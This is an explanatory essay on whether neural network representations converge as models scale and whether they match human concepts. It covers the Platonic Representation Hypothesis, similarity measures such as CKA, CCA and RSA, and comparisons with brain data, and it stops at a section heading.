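# Do neural representations converge on human concepts as models scale?

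## What would count as convergence?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. These numbers result from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (internal settings, often billions of them) until its outputs score well on some task. Two networks with different starting points or different training data therefore end up with different numbers for the same photograph. For about a decade, researchers have reported that the pattern among the numbers can still be much the same across networks, and some argue that it becomes more so as networks get larger and better. Researchers often also claim that the shared pattern matches the one in people's brains and in their judgements of similarity, though either claim could be true without the other.

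### Representations and their similarity structure

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it assigns to that input. A very small network might represent a photograph of a robin as (0.9, 0.8), a sparrow as (0.8, 0.9) and a trout as (0.1, 0.3). Plotted on a graph, the robin and the sparrow are 0.14 apart, and the trout is more than 0.9 from both. A second network might represent the robin as (8, −9), the sparrow as (9, −8) and the trout as (3, −1). None of the numbers match, but every distance is exactly ten times the corresponding distance in the first network, so the birds are again close together and the trout is far from both, in the same proportions. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers per input, but distances work the same way.

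The pattern of distances is the representation's similarity structure, and representational similarity is how closely two such patterns agree. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines both formally. A representation is a function $f$ that maps each input $x$ to a vector of $n$ numbers. Its similarity structure is the table of inner products $K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$, each calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A similarity score is a single number that measures how well two of these tables match. Many papers call the match "representational alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human values.

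The reason to compare distances instead of the numbers themselves is that the order of the units in a network is arbitrary (a unit is the part that produces one of the numbers). Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) point out in *Convergent Learning* that shuffling the units, along with their outgoing connections to match, gives an equivalent network. The problem is worse in brains. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) argue in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* that no neuron-to-neuron match between two individuals can exist, because different individuals have different numbers of neurons.

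A network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, so it has as many representations of a robin as it has layers. The networks that Li and colleagues studied had eight layers, with 96 channels in the first and 4,096 units in the sixth. Early layers of image networks tend to detect edges at particular angles, while later layers carry more information about which object is present. Photos of a robin and a trout against the same grey gravel may therefore have similar representations in an early layer and very different ones in a late layer, so a claim that two networks agree has to specify the layers.

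Networks also differ in their training objective, the quantity that training improves. One network learns to name the object in a photograph, another to fill in hidden patches of a photograph, and a third to predict the next word of a text. They also differ in modality, the kind of data they take in, such as images, text or sound. Researchers need paired data to compare a vision model with a language model. Huh and colleagues used Wikipedia photographs and their captions to check whether photographs that lie close together in the vision model have captions that lie close together in the language model.

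### How the question arose

The idea of comparing the relations among things, rather than the things one by one, comes from psychology. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey across three fields, traces it to Shepard and Chipman in 1970. Edelman and colleagues applied it to brain scans in 1998. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini made it a general method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), which relates brain recordings, behaviour and computer models without matching them part by part. In the same year, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared the responses of two monkeys and four people to the same 92 photographs. The monkey data came from electrodes recording 674 single neurons, and the human data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity. Both came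 from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The distances between responses to different photographs matched well across the two species. In both, responses to animate things were separated from responses to inanimate ones, and faces and bodies formed clusters within the animate group. Even the finer distances within a category tended to agree between species.

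Deep networks entered the comparison in 2014, when Yamins, Hong and colleagues, in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, tested thousands of candidate networks against 168 neurons in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques. The better a network was at telling objects apart, the better a weighted sum of its outputs predicted how the neurons would respond to new images. The correlation between object recognition performance and neural prediction was 0.55 among networks drawn at random and 0.78 among networks optimised for recognition, though the optimisation used no neural data. A year later, Li and colleagues asked how far networks resemble one another, and called the possibility "convergent learning". Huh and colleagues (2024) combined these lines of work in the hypothesis that networks of all kinds are converging on a shared statistical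 model of reality. The hypothesis has since been retested, but You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, still describe the notion of convergence as underspecified.

### Bigger, better, and more alike

Scale refers to a model's number of parameters and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Capability is its measured performance on tasks. The two usually rise together, and researchers often use the terms interchangeably, but they support different explanations of convergence. If scale drives convergence, a large network should have representations similar to those of other large networks even if its training went badly, whereas if capability drives it, a small network that performs well should also resemble the large ones.

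Huh and colleagues sorted 78 vision models by capability, measured as performance on a battery of visual tasks, and found that the more capable models resembled one another more. Yamins and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared networks with brains. They defined each network by 57 settings, including the number of layers, and none of these correlated with the network's match to inferior temporal (IT) cortex nearly as strongly as performance did. However, the networks had only one to three layers, so they varied little in scale by current standards.

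Equally capable networks can have different representations, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They trained four copies of one network on the same images from different random starting points. The copies named the right object 58.65 to 58.84 per cent of the time. The team then paired each unit in one copy with the unit in another copy whose activity correlated best with it across images. In the first layer, some units had a near-perfect counterpart, while for others the best correlation was about 0.3. Part of the mismatch was superficial, since groups of units in two networks often represented the same information but divided it differently among the individual units. However, some features in one network had no clear counterpart in the other.

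That study measured how similar representations were at one model size and one accuracy, and "convergent" in its title means "largely the same". In the later debate, convergence means that representational similarity rises with scale or capability. If pairs of small models score 0.8 out of 1 and pairs of large models also score 0.8, the models agree closely but are not converging. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is convergence, even though the models still have little in common. Similarity can also stop rising before it reaches full agreement, and there are reasons to expect this across modalities. Huh and colleagues give the example of touch, which could convey the shapes in a scene but not the colours.

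### Three stand-ins for human concepts

Nobody can inspect a person's concept of a robin directly. Research on whether models match "human concepts" uses one of three substitutes.

The first is brain responses. They are attractive because they are internal states, like a network's representations, and because nobody has to put anything into words. But the instruments capture only a small part of the brain's activity. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, note that electrodes miss most of the cells and that fMRI averages the activity of many neurons over space and time. Researchers also have to choose a region, and IT is a visual region, so what someone knows about a robin's song or winter habits may well be stored elsewhere. Some of the best-known results, including those of Yamins and colleagues,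 come from monkeys. A network's success at predicting monkey neurons is good evidence about primate vision but weaker evidence about human concepts.

The second substitute is people's judgements of similarity. Mur and colleagues had 16 people arrange 96 photographs on a screen, placing similar ones close together, and combined the arrangements into one table of distances. Other studies ask people which of three objects is the odd one out. These judgements reflect what people know and think about a thing, including knowledge that may not be held in any single brain region. Their weakness is that similarity depends on what people are comparing. A robin is closer to a bat than to a penguin if they compare flight, but closer to the penguin if they compare ancestry.

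Convergence could also be measured against the categories that words name. These are public and easy to check, and many image collections include them as labels. They are also coarse. "Bird" covers robins, sparrows and penguins without indicating which two are more alike. Yamins and colleagues found that a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of every object's category predicted IT neurons better than chance but clearly less well than their best network did, so the neurons carry structure that category names miss. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics* (Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur, 2016) likewise starts from evidence that visual features and category membership both contribute to IT responses and to similarity judgements. Labels are also a problem as a test when the network was trained on them. A model trained on thousands of pictures marked "robin" will group robins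 together, which reveals little about whether it would have done so without the labels.

Measurements of the visual brain and human judgements of similarity do not agree very well. Using 96 photographs, Mur and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between distances in human inferior temporal (IT) cortex and distances in human judgement. Both separated animate from inanimate things, but the judgements put much more weight on the divisions between humans and other animals and between natural and man-made objects. Human IT was closer to monkey IT than to the human judgements. A network could therefore match the visual brain but not the judgements, or the reverse, so testing only one leaves half of the question about people unanswered.

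People also differ from one another in their concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked some 1,800 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half of the participants judged animals and half judged politicians. People gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time when a question was repeated, but two people picked at random agreed, by the study's measure, only about half the time. Some of the comparisons were surely hard (a finch is not much like a seal or a dolphin), but each person's consistency makes it unlikely that they were guessing. Marti and colleagues estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty distinguishable conceptual variants. Concepts also differ between languages. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages in which number and kinship words matched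 most closely, and words for natural kinds and common actions matched much less well. The "human similarity structure" in a paper on neural networks is usually an average over people, and it may not match any one person's judgements.

### Four possible outcomes

Agreement among models and agreement with people can come together or apart, and agreement with people can be partial. That leaves four outcomes.

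1. Models agree with each other and with people. Similarity among models would rise with scale or capability, the match to brains, judgements and word categories would rise alongside it, and the features that models share would be the same ones that people use. Huh and colleagues lean this way. They report that strong vision models form a tight cluster, and cite studies in which networks resemble the brain as well.
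2. Models agree with each other but not with people. Similarity among models would climb while the match to people stalled or fell. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which object-recognition models that performed better often matched human judgements worse. Those models are old now, but the result shows that the two trends can part.
3. Models agree with people only in part, each in its own way. Every model would get a middling score against the human data, and whatever the human data failed to explain in one model would differ from what they failed to explain in the next.
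4. Models agree with neither. Both scores would stay low or flat as models grew, or an apparent rise would vanish after a correction for the similarity that chance alone produces. Units without a counterpart, like those that Li and colleagues found, would be the rule in large models.

Two models can both resemble people without resembling each other, unless their resemblance to people is strong. If each model's table of distances correlates with the human table at $r$, the correlation between the two models' tables can be as low as $2r^2 - 1$. At $r = 0.9$ this minimum is 0.62, so two very humanlike models must also be similar to each other. At $r = 0.7$ it is just below zero, so both models could match people fairly well and be unrelated to each other. Similarity between models does not constrain their similarity to people, since two identical models can both be nothing like people.

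Which outcome a study finds also depends on how lenient its comparison is. Muttenthaler et al. describe vision models that matched human judgements poorly without modification and much better after a learned linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the directions of the representation space. For example, a network might place the robin nearest to a red apple because colour dominates its distances, but also have a fainter direction that separates animals from fruit. Stretching that direction would move the robin next to the sparrow. Whether the network agreed with people all along is partly a matter of definition. Leniency also affects measured agreement among models. You et al. find that vision and language models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but that the trend flattens as the test requires closer agreement on the distances between items.

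## How is the similarity of two representations measured?

How lenient a comparison is depends on which differences between two representations it ignores. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty measures and classifies them by their invariances, the changes to a representation that don't affect the score. Nearly all the measures are invariant to the order of the units, because that order is arbitrary, but they differ in which more substantial changes they ignore.

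In the earlier example, one network represents a robin as (0.9, 0.8), a sparrow as (0.8, 0.9) and a trout as (0.1, 0.3). The other represents them as (8, −9), (9, −8) and (3, −1), which are the same points after a quarter turn and a tenfold enlargement. Rotation preserves every distance between the points, and rescaling multiplies every distance by the same factor, so the distances keep their proportions. A measure that is invariant to rotation and rescaling therefore gives the two networks a perfect similarity score.

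An invertible linear map can do much more. It can mix the numbers and stretch some directions more than others, as long as the original numbers can be recovered. Suppose the first new number is the sum of the two old ones and the second is a hundred times their difference. The robin becomes (1.7, 10), the sparrow (1.7, −10) and the trout (0.4, −20). No information is lost, but the sparrow is now 20 from the robin and only about 10 from the trout. Some measures treat the old and new versions as identical, and whether they should is one of the main disputes about method.

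### Neighbours and distances

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that two representations have in common:

$$\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert S_i\cap T_i\rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, $S_i$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in one representation, and $T_i$ is the corresponding set in the other. The bars denote the number of items that the two sets share. If a robin's ten nearest photographs in a vision model and its ten nearest captions in a language model have four items in common, the robin contributes 0.4. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) follows the procedure of Huh and colleagues, which scales every vector to the same length, caps extreme values and then finds each item's neighbours by inner product.

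The score counts only each item's nearest neighbours, regardless of how close they are. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions with $k = 10$. Of the 523,776 possible pairings among those 1,024 items, at most 10,240, or 2 per cent, can join an item to one of its ten nearest neighbours. The score depends heavily on $k$. For one vision model and one language model on the same 1,024 pairs, Koepke and colleagues report 0.135 with $k = 10$ and 0.058 with $k = 1$. If $k$ is large enough to include every other item, the score is 1 for any two representations.

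Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses all the pairs. The researcher lists the distances between every two items in one representation, makes the same list for the other, and correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}(d_X,d_Y)$$

Each list has $n(n-1)/2$ entries, or 4,186 for the 92 photographs that Kriegeskorte and colleagues used. RSA is a family of measures, because the researcher chooses both a distance and a type of correlation. With straight-line distance, the score is invariant to rotation and rescaling. The original version measured the similarity of two response patterns by their correlation, which rotation can change because the calculation subtracts each pattern's average across units and a rotation mixes the units. It also compared the two lists by rank, so only the order of the distances counted.

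Every pair has one entry in the list, and in most collections few pairs are close neighbours. RSA scores therefore depend mainly on broad divisions, such as animals versus plants, and much less on which birds are closest to each other.

### Directions of variation

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the full tables of numbers. Let $X$ be the table for one network, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and $Y$ the table for the other, after subtracting each column's average. Then

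$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Up to a constant, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing networks and showed that the numerator has a second reading: multiply the two tables of inner products between items, entry by entry, and add up the results. So CKA compares similarity structures too. The neuroscientist Alex Williams notes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, although researchers routinely treat them as separate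 tools.

CKA gives the most weight to directions with high variance. A direction in a representation is a weighted sum of the units, for example one that runs from plants to animals, and its variance is how widely the items spread along it. Kornblith and colleagues rewrote the formula as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each network, in which each pair's overlap is multiplied by both variances. Suppose two networks each spread the items along two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 100 along one and 10 along the other. If they share the strong direction and their weak directions are unrelated, CKA is 0.99. If they share only the weak direction, it is 0.01. Two networks can therefore score near 1 and still differ a lot. Kornblith and colleagues trained networks whose second-to-last layer had 64 units, and in that layer two networks had only about ten dimensions in common, roughly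 one for each of the ten kinds of object they were trained to classify. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide layers also push CKA above zero even for unrelated representations.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores variance altogether. It finds the weighted sum of units in one network and the weighted sum in the other that correlate best across items, then the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

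$$\rho_i=\max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\,Yv_i)$$

The usual score is the average of these correlations. Applying any invertible linear map to either representation leaves the score unchanged, because the weights can undo any stretching or mixing. In the example with two directions, the score is 0.5 whichever direction the networks share.

Raghu and colleagues, who introduced a variant of CCA for neural networks in 2017, defended this invariance by arguing that a network's next layer could reverse any such map without changing the output. Researchers also test this directly by joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to scale. Networks trained from different random starting points tend to have the same high-variance directions, so a measure that ignores variance discards something the networks have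 in common. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are items, such as layers of 4,096 units tested on 1,000 photographs. Some weighted sum of the units in such a layer can usually reproduce any pattern across the items, so all these layers get the same score, whatever the networks have learned.

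Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues introduced, is a partial remedy. It discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough to account for 99 per cent of the total, and then applies CCA to the rest. All the remaining directions count equally. Unlike CCA, SVCCA can give a different score after an invertible linear map, because the map can change which directions are kept.

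Procrustes distance is the gap that remains between two clouds of points after the best possible rotation has brought them together:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\left(\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*\right)^{1/2}$$

$Q$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space in different directions). A distance of zero means that the clouds coincide. Rescaling one network changes the distance unless the researcher first gives both clouds the same overall size. High-variance directions count most, as in CKA, but they dominate less. With both clouds scaled to size 1, the distance runs from 0 to 1.41, and it is 0.43 when the two example networks share the strong direction and 1.35 when they share the weak one. Procrustes distance also obeys the triangle inequality,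 so if one network is close to a second and the second is close to a third, the first cannot be far from the third. Williams values this property because it lets researchers place many networks and brain regions on a single map.

| Measure | Rotation | Rescaling | Any invertible linear map | What counts most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | No effect | No effect | Can change it | Each item's $k$ closest items |
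| RSA | No effect with straight-line distance | No effect | Can change it | Broad divisions among items |
| Linear CKA | No effect | No effect | Can change it | High-variance directions |
| CCA | No effect | No effect | No effect | All directions equally |
| SVCCA | No effect | No effect | Can change it | All retained directions equally |
| Procrustes distance | No effect | Changes it unless sizes are equalised | Can change it | High-variance directions, less steeply than CKA |

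Kornblith and colleagues tested several measures on a problem with a plausible right answer. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points and, for each layer in one copy, looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked that layer 99.3 per cent of the time. SVCCA picked it 9.9 or 15.1 per cent of the time, depending on how the team averaged the correlations, and no version of plain CCA did better than 10.6 per cent. This gap is weaker evidence against SVCCA and CCA than it seems, because all the measures did reasonably well on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A measure could also tell layers apart perfectly in this test and still give a misleading idea of how much two networks have in common.

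### Opposite verdicts on six items

Two measures can disagree completely about a single pair of representations. Suppose that two networks, A and B, each place six items along a line:

| | Robin | Sparrow | Salmon | Trout | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

In both networks, the robin and the sparrow are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the salmon and the trout, and the oak and the elm. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ is therefore 1, the highest possible. But A puts the birds near the fish and far from the trees, while B puts them near the trees and far from the fish. In A, the robin is 10 from the salmon and 30 from the oak, and in B these distances are swapped. Across all 15 pairs, the Pearson correlation between the distances in A and those in B is about 0.04, so by RSA the networks show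 almost no agreement. The rank correlation is also about 0.04, and linear CKA is 0.02.

The reverse is just as easy to construct. Suppose one network places four birds at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line, and four trees at 100, 101, 103 and 104. A second network is identical except that the two middle birds trade places with each other, as do the two middle trees. Every item then has a different nearest neighbour in the second network, so the score with $k = 1$ is 0. The correlation between the two networks' pairwise distances is still above 0.99, because the gap between birds and trees is much larger than any distance within either group.

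Both measures give correct results in both cases. A and B group the items into the same pairs but differ in how the pairs relate to one another. The neighbour score is suited to testing whether the networks place close relatives together, while RSA is suited to testing whether they organise animals and plants in the same way. Increasing $k$ makes the neighbour score reflect more of this broader organisation. For A and B, the score falls to 0.5 at $k = 2$ and 0.33 at $k = 3$, then rises again as the neighbour sets come to include nearly all the items.

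You et al. point out that the neighbour score differs from RSA and CKA in two ways. It uses only close items, and it compares which items are related without comparing the size of any distance. To separate these differences, they use a measure that covers the whole layout but still ignores the size of the distances. It joins all the items in each representation into one network of links with the smallest possible total length, then calculates the share of links the two networks have in common. A and B share three links out of five, a score of 0.6. You et al. also made a version of the neighbour score that gives less credit for a shared neighbour if its distance differs between the two representations. With $k = 1$, that version still gives A and B a perfect score, because nearest neighbours are 1 apart in both. For these six items, then, the conflict comes entirely from the difference between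 comparing nearby items and comparing the whole layout.

### Comparing a network with a brain

Researchers can apply RSA to a brain without changing the method. They calculate the distances between the brain's responses to each pair of stimuli and correlate them with the network's distances. The main alternative is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain responses from a network's representation. Yamins and colleagues used this kind of model when they predicted the responses of macaque neurons with weighted sums.

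To fit an encoding model, researchers show the same stimuli to the network and to the animal or person. This gives a table $X$ of the network's numbers and a table $Y$ of brain responses, with a row for each stimulus in both. In most studies, as a Stanford lecture on mapping models to brains explains, the link between the two is linear. The researchers set some stimuli aside and use the others to find the weights $W$ that minimise

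$$\lVert Y-XW\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights. A layer often has more units than there are stimuli, so without a penalty the regression could fit the training data perfectly, including the noise. The researchers then use the weights to predict responses to the stimuli they set aside. The score is usually the correlation between predicted and actual responses, or $R^2$, the share of the variance in the actual responses that the predictions explain.

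Even a perfect model would not reach an $R^2$ of 1, because a neuron responds somewhat differently each time the animal sees the same photograph. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could achieve given this variation, and researchers estimate it by showing the same photographs repeatedly. If half the variance in a neuron's recorded responses comes from the photographs and half from noise, the ceiling on $R^2$ is 0.5, and a model that scores 0.4 has explained 80 per cent of the variance that any model could explain. Without this correction, a region with noisy recordings would look less like the network than a region with clean ones, even if the network modelled both equally well. However, if researchers underestimate the ceiling, every model looks better than it is.

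An encoding model can score well even if the two similarity structures are very different. Suppose a network's responses to photographs have a variance of 100 along a colour direction and 10 along an animacy direction, and a brain region's responses have the same two directions with the variances swapped. Regression can shrink the colour direction and stretch the animacy direction, so it predicts the region perfectly apart from noise, even though linear CKA between the two is only 0.2.

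This kind of adjustment makes a large difference. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared networks with human IT cortex and found that trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. Fitting the networks' features to the brain data improved the match by a further 124 per cent. The networks seem to have had many of the same features as the brain, but in different proportions.

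Whether the proportions should count depends on the question. A good regression score means that the brain's responses can be reconstructed from the network's, but the reverse may not hold, since the network may represent a great deal that the brain region does not. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance give the same result in both directions and penalise the extra material. Because regression is asymmetric, Williams warns in The Transmitter against treating predictive accuracy as similarity. Some flexibility in the mapping is still hard to avoid, because even two animals' brains do not match neuron for neuron. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) therefore uses the mappings needed to get from one animal's responses to another's as the standard for how flexible a mapping from network to brain should be.

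Testing on held-out stimuli guards against memorised noise but not against confounds. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture are correlated, so a network that represents only texture can predict a brain region that represents only shape, even on new photographs, as long as the correlation holds there too. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), cited by Gröger and colleagues, warn that regressions with very many features can also inflate scores and may fail to identify the models that are actually brain-like. Electrodes also record from a limited number of neurons, and according to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), small samples of neurons distort both SVCCA and CKA in predictable ways.

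### How much the measures disagree in practice

The six items show that measures can disagree, and the evidence suggests that the choice of measure also matters for real networks. Soni and colleagues argued in a 2024 preprint that conclusions about which networks are most like the brain depend strongly on the measure. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites their work for the claim that different measures rank the same models inconsistently, and adds that researchers often give no explicit reason for their choice. Inconsistent rankings are a serious problem for claims about scale, which depend on whether larger models rank higher.

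*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* summarises several published trends that conflict. On Brain-Score, a public benchmark that relies heavily on regression, more accurate image classifiers tended to score higher, although the trend levelled off among the most accurate. In one study that used RSA, neither scale nor architecture significantly improved the match to human similarity judgements. In another, more complex models matched human neural activity less well. Not all of this conflict is due to the measures, since the studies also used different human data.

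A model's measured similarity to humans depends heavily on which human data it is compared with. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert et al., 2024) compared models' scores on neural data with their scores on behavioural data and found low correlations, some of them negative. Mur and colleagues likewise found limited agreement between human IT cortex and human judgement, so a model that closely matches one will not necessarily match the other.

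One way to choose among measures is to test whether they distinguish networks that behave differently. Bo and colleagues use this test in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024). Klabunde and colleagues explain that two networks with different outputs must differ in at least one layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference, but two networks with the same outputs can have quite different representations. This test can therefore show that a measure is too lenient, but not that it is too strict.

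Kornblith and colleagues call measuring representational similarity "an ill-defined problem" because nobody has settled which aspects of a representation should count. Williams recommends reporting several measures and opposes ranking models on a single leaderboard. Reporting several measures would at least show where they disagree, but it also makes it easier for researchers to emphasise whichever score suits their hypothesis, unless they decide in advance what each measure is supposed to test.

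## What does the platonic representation hypothesis claim?

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began meeting to discuss how scaling might affect a network's representations. According to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), it was unclear then why training larger networks on more data made them better at so many tasks. The four researchers published their answer in 2024 as a position paper, which surveys other people's results, adds some experiments and argues for a hypothesis that goes well beyond this evidence.

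### The hypothesis and its name

Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when their objectives, training data and modalities differ. Researchers can test for this convergence by measuring representational similarity in weak and strong models. It is much harder to test whether the networks are converging to a model of reality in particular.

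According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are two kinds of record of events in the world. Some events occur together more often than others (robins are often seen in gardens, for example), and both kinds of record reflect these patterns. A network that learns enough of the patterns from text should therefore develop much the same similarity structure as one that learns them from photographs. The words "robin" and "sparrow" would be about as close in the language model as pictures of the two birds are in the vision model.

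The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the outside world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In the hypothesis, the networks are the prisoners, the training data are the shadows, and the outside world is the ordinary world rather than Plato's realm of ideal forms beyond the senses. Huh and colleagues also compare their view to convergent realism, the position in the philosophy of science that scientific theories are converging on the truth.

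*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2026 critique, rejects this account of the endpoint, arguing that the probabilities of events in the world are not a representation, so representations could not converge on them. But Huh and colleagues describe a representation *of* those probabilities. They work out mathematically what it could look like in an idealised world, and stress that this is only one candidate. The critique has more force against the experiments, which, apart from a small study of colour, compare networks with other networks and not with any independent record of the world's statistics.

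### A stronger claim than "all good networks are alike"

An earlier and weaker idea is that all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) calls this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, and contrasts it with a "snowflakes" scenario, in which equally good networks have completely incompatible internal representations.

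They used model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trainable layer, and measured how much accuracy the combined network lost. Pairs that differed only in their random starting point lost at most about 3 percentage points. Pairs with the same architecture lost at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labelled images and the other from unlabelled ones. Early layers trained on more data even improved a weaker network. However, CKA gave inconsistent results on the same kinds of pairs, with some scores near zero, so here too the conclusion depended on how lenient the test was.

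In the Anna Karenina scenario, successful networks are alike. The platonic hypothesis adds that what they share must reflect the statistics of the world. Networks could be alike without meeting this condition. If people mostly photographed robins in snow, for example, every good vision model might place robins near winter scenes, and the similarity between models would reflect a habit of photographers. For this reason, agreement between networks trained on different data is better evidence for the platonic hypothesis than agreement between networks trained on the same data, and agreement between vision and language models is better still. But even agreement between vision and language models could reflect people's habits, because the same people produce much of the text and many of the photographs on the internet. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement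 about categories.

### Seventy-eight vision models

In the first experiment in their 2024 paper, Huh and colleagues used 78 vision models to test whether such models become more alike as they improve. Seventeen were vision transformers, ranging from tiny to giant and trained in several ways. Another 60 were ResNets, an older design, which the team chose to cover dozens of training datasets, including synthetic images. The last was an untrained ResNet with random parameters.

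The team rated the models on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which cover natural photographs, specialised images and structured images. For each task, they trained a linear classifier on each model's representation. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among all 78 models. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using $k = 10$ and 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365.

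The average score was higher in the groups that solved more tasks. On a map by Huh and colleagues that placed similar models close together, the strong models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

This supports the Anna Karenina scenario, but the design does not separate good performance from similar training. A network trained only on synthetic images may both do badly on VTAB and have unusual neighbours because it was never trained on photographs. If the strong group consists mostly of networks trained on large collections of photographs, their similarity may come as much from those collections as from their ability. The experiment also sorted models by capability, so it cannot show the effect of size alone. The paper's evidence on scale comes from earlier studies, including the one by Kornblith and colleagues.

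### Photographs and their captions

The second experiment, which is the main evidence for the platonic part of the hypothesis, compared vision models with language models. The team compared each Wikipedia photograph's nearest neighbours in the vision models with its caption's nearest neighbours in the language models, using the 1,024 photographs and their captions and again setting $k = 10$. The language models, of which there were 11 according to Quanta Magazine, came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which were already dated when the paper appeared. The vision models were transformers trained in five ways.

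A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so Huh and colleagues averaged these into one vector per caption. Using only the last token's vector gave no strong sign of alignment. They did not know which layers should match, so they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Larger models tend to have more layers, which gives them more chances at a high score. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) notes that both the depth and the width of models can distort such scores.

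The team rated each language model by how well it predicted four million tokens of web text. Similarity to the vision models rose roughly linearly with this rating, and better vision models were also more similar to the language models. The highest scores came from CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, which makes its agreement with language models less surprising. That agreement fell after further training on image classification. The highest similarity score in the experiment was only 0.16 out of 1.

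Huh and colleagues then tested whether language models that are more similar to vision models also do better on particular language tasks. They added newer families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, and compared each language model with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions. Models more similar to DINOv2 did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about how everyday situations continue, and the relationship was again roughly linear. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores stayed low until similarity was fairly high, then climbed quickly.

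Neither result shows that resembling a vision model makes a language model better, because a larger model with more training is likely to improve on all these measures at once. The mathematics result is also harder to explain, since little of what a photograph shows helps with arithmetic. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found no significant link between alignment and GSM8K scores in a later set of models.

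Huh and colleagues also varied the length of the captions, using a language model to shorten very detailed image descriptions to several lengths. Average similarity between vision and language models rose with caption length. This fits the hypothesis, because a fuller description preserves more of what the photograph records. It also means that the similarity score for two models depends on the captions used in the test as well as on the models.

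### The choice of measure and the meaning of 0.16

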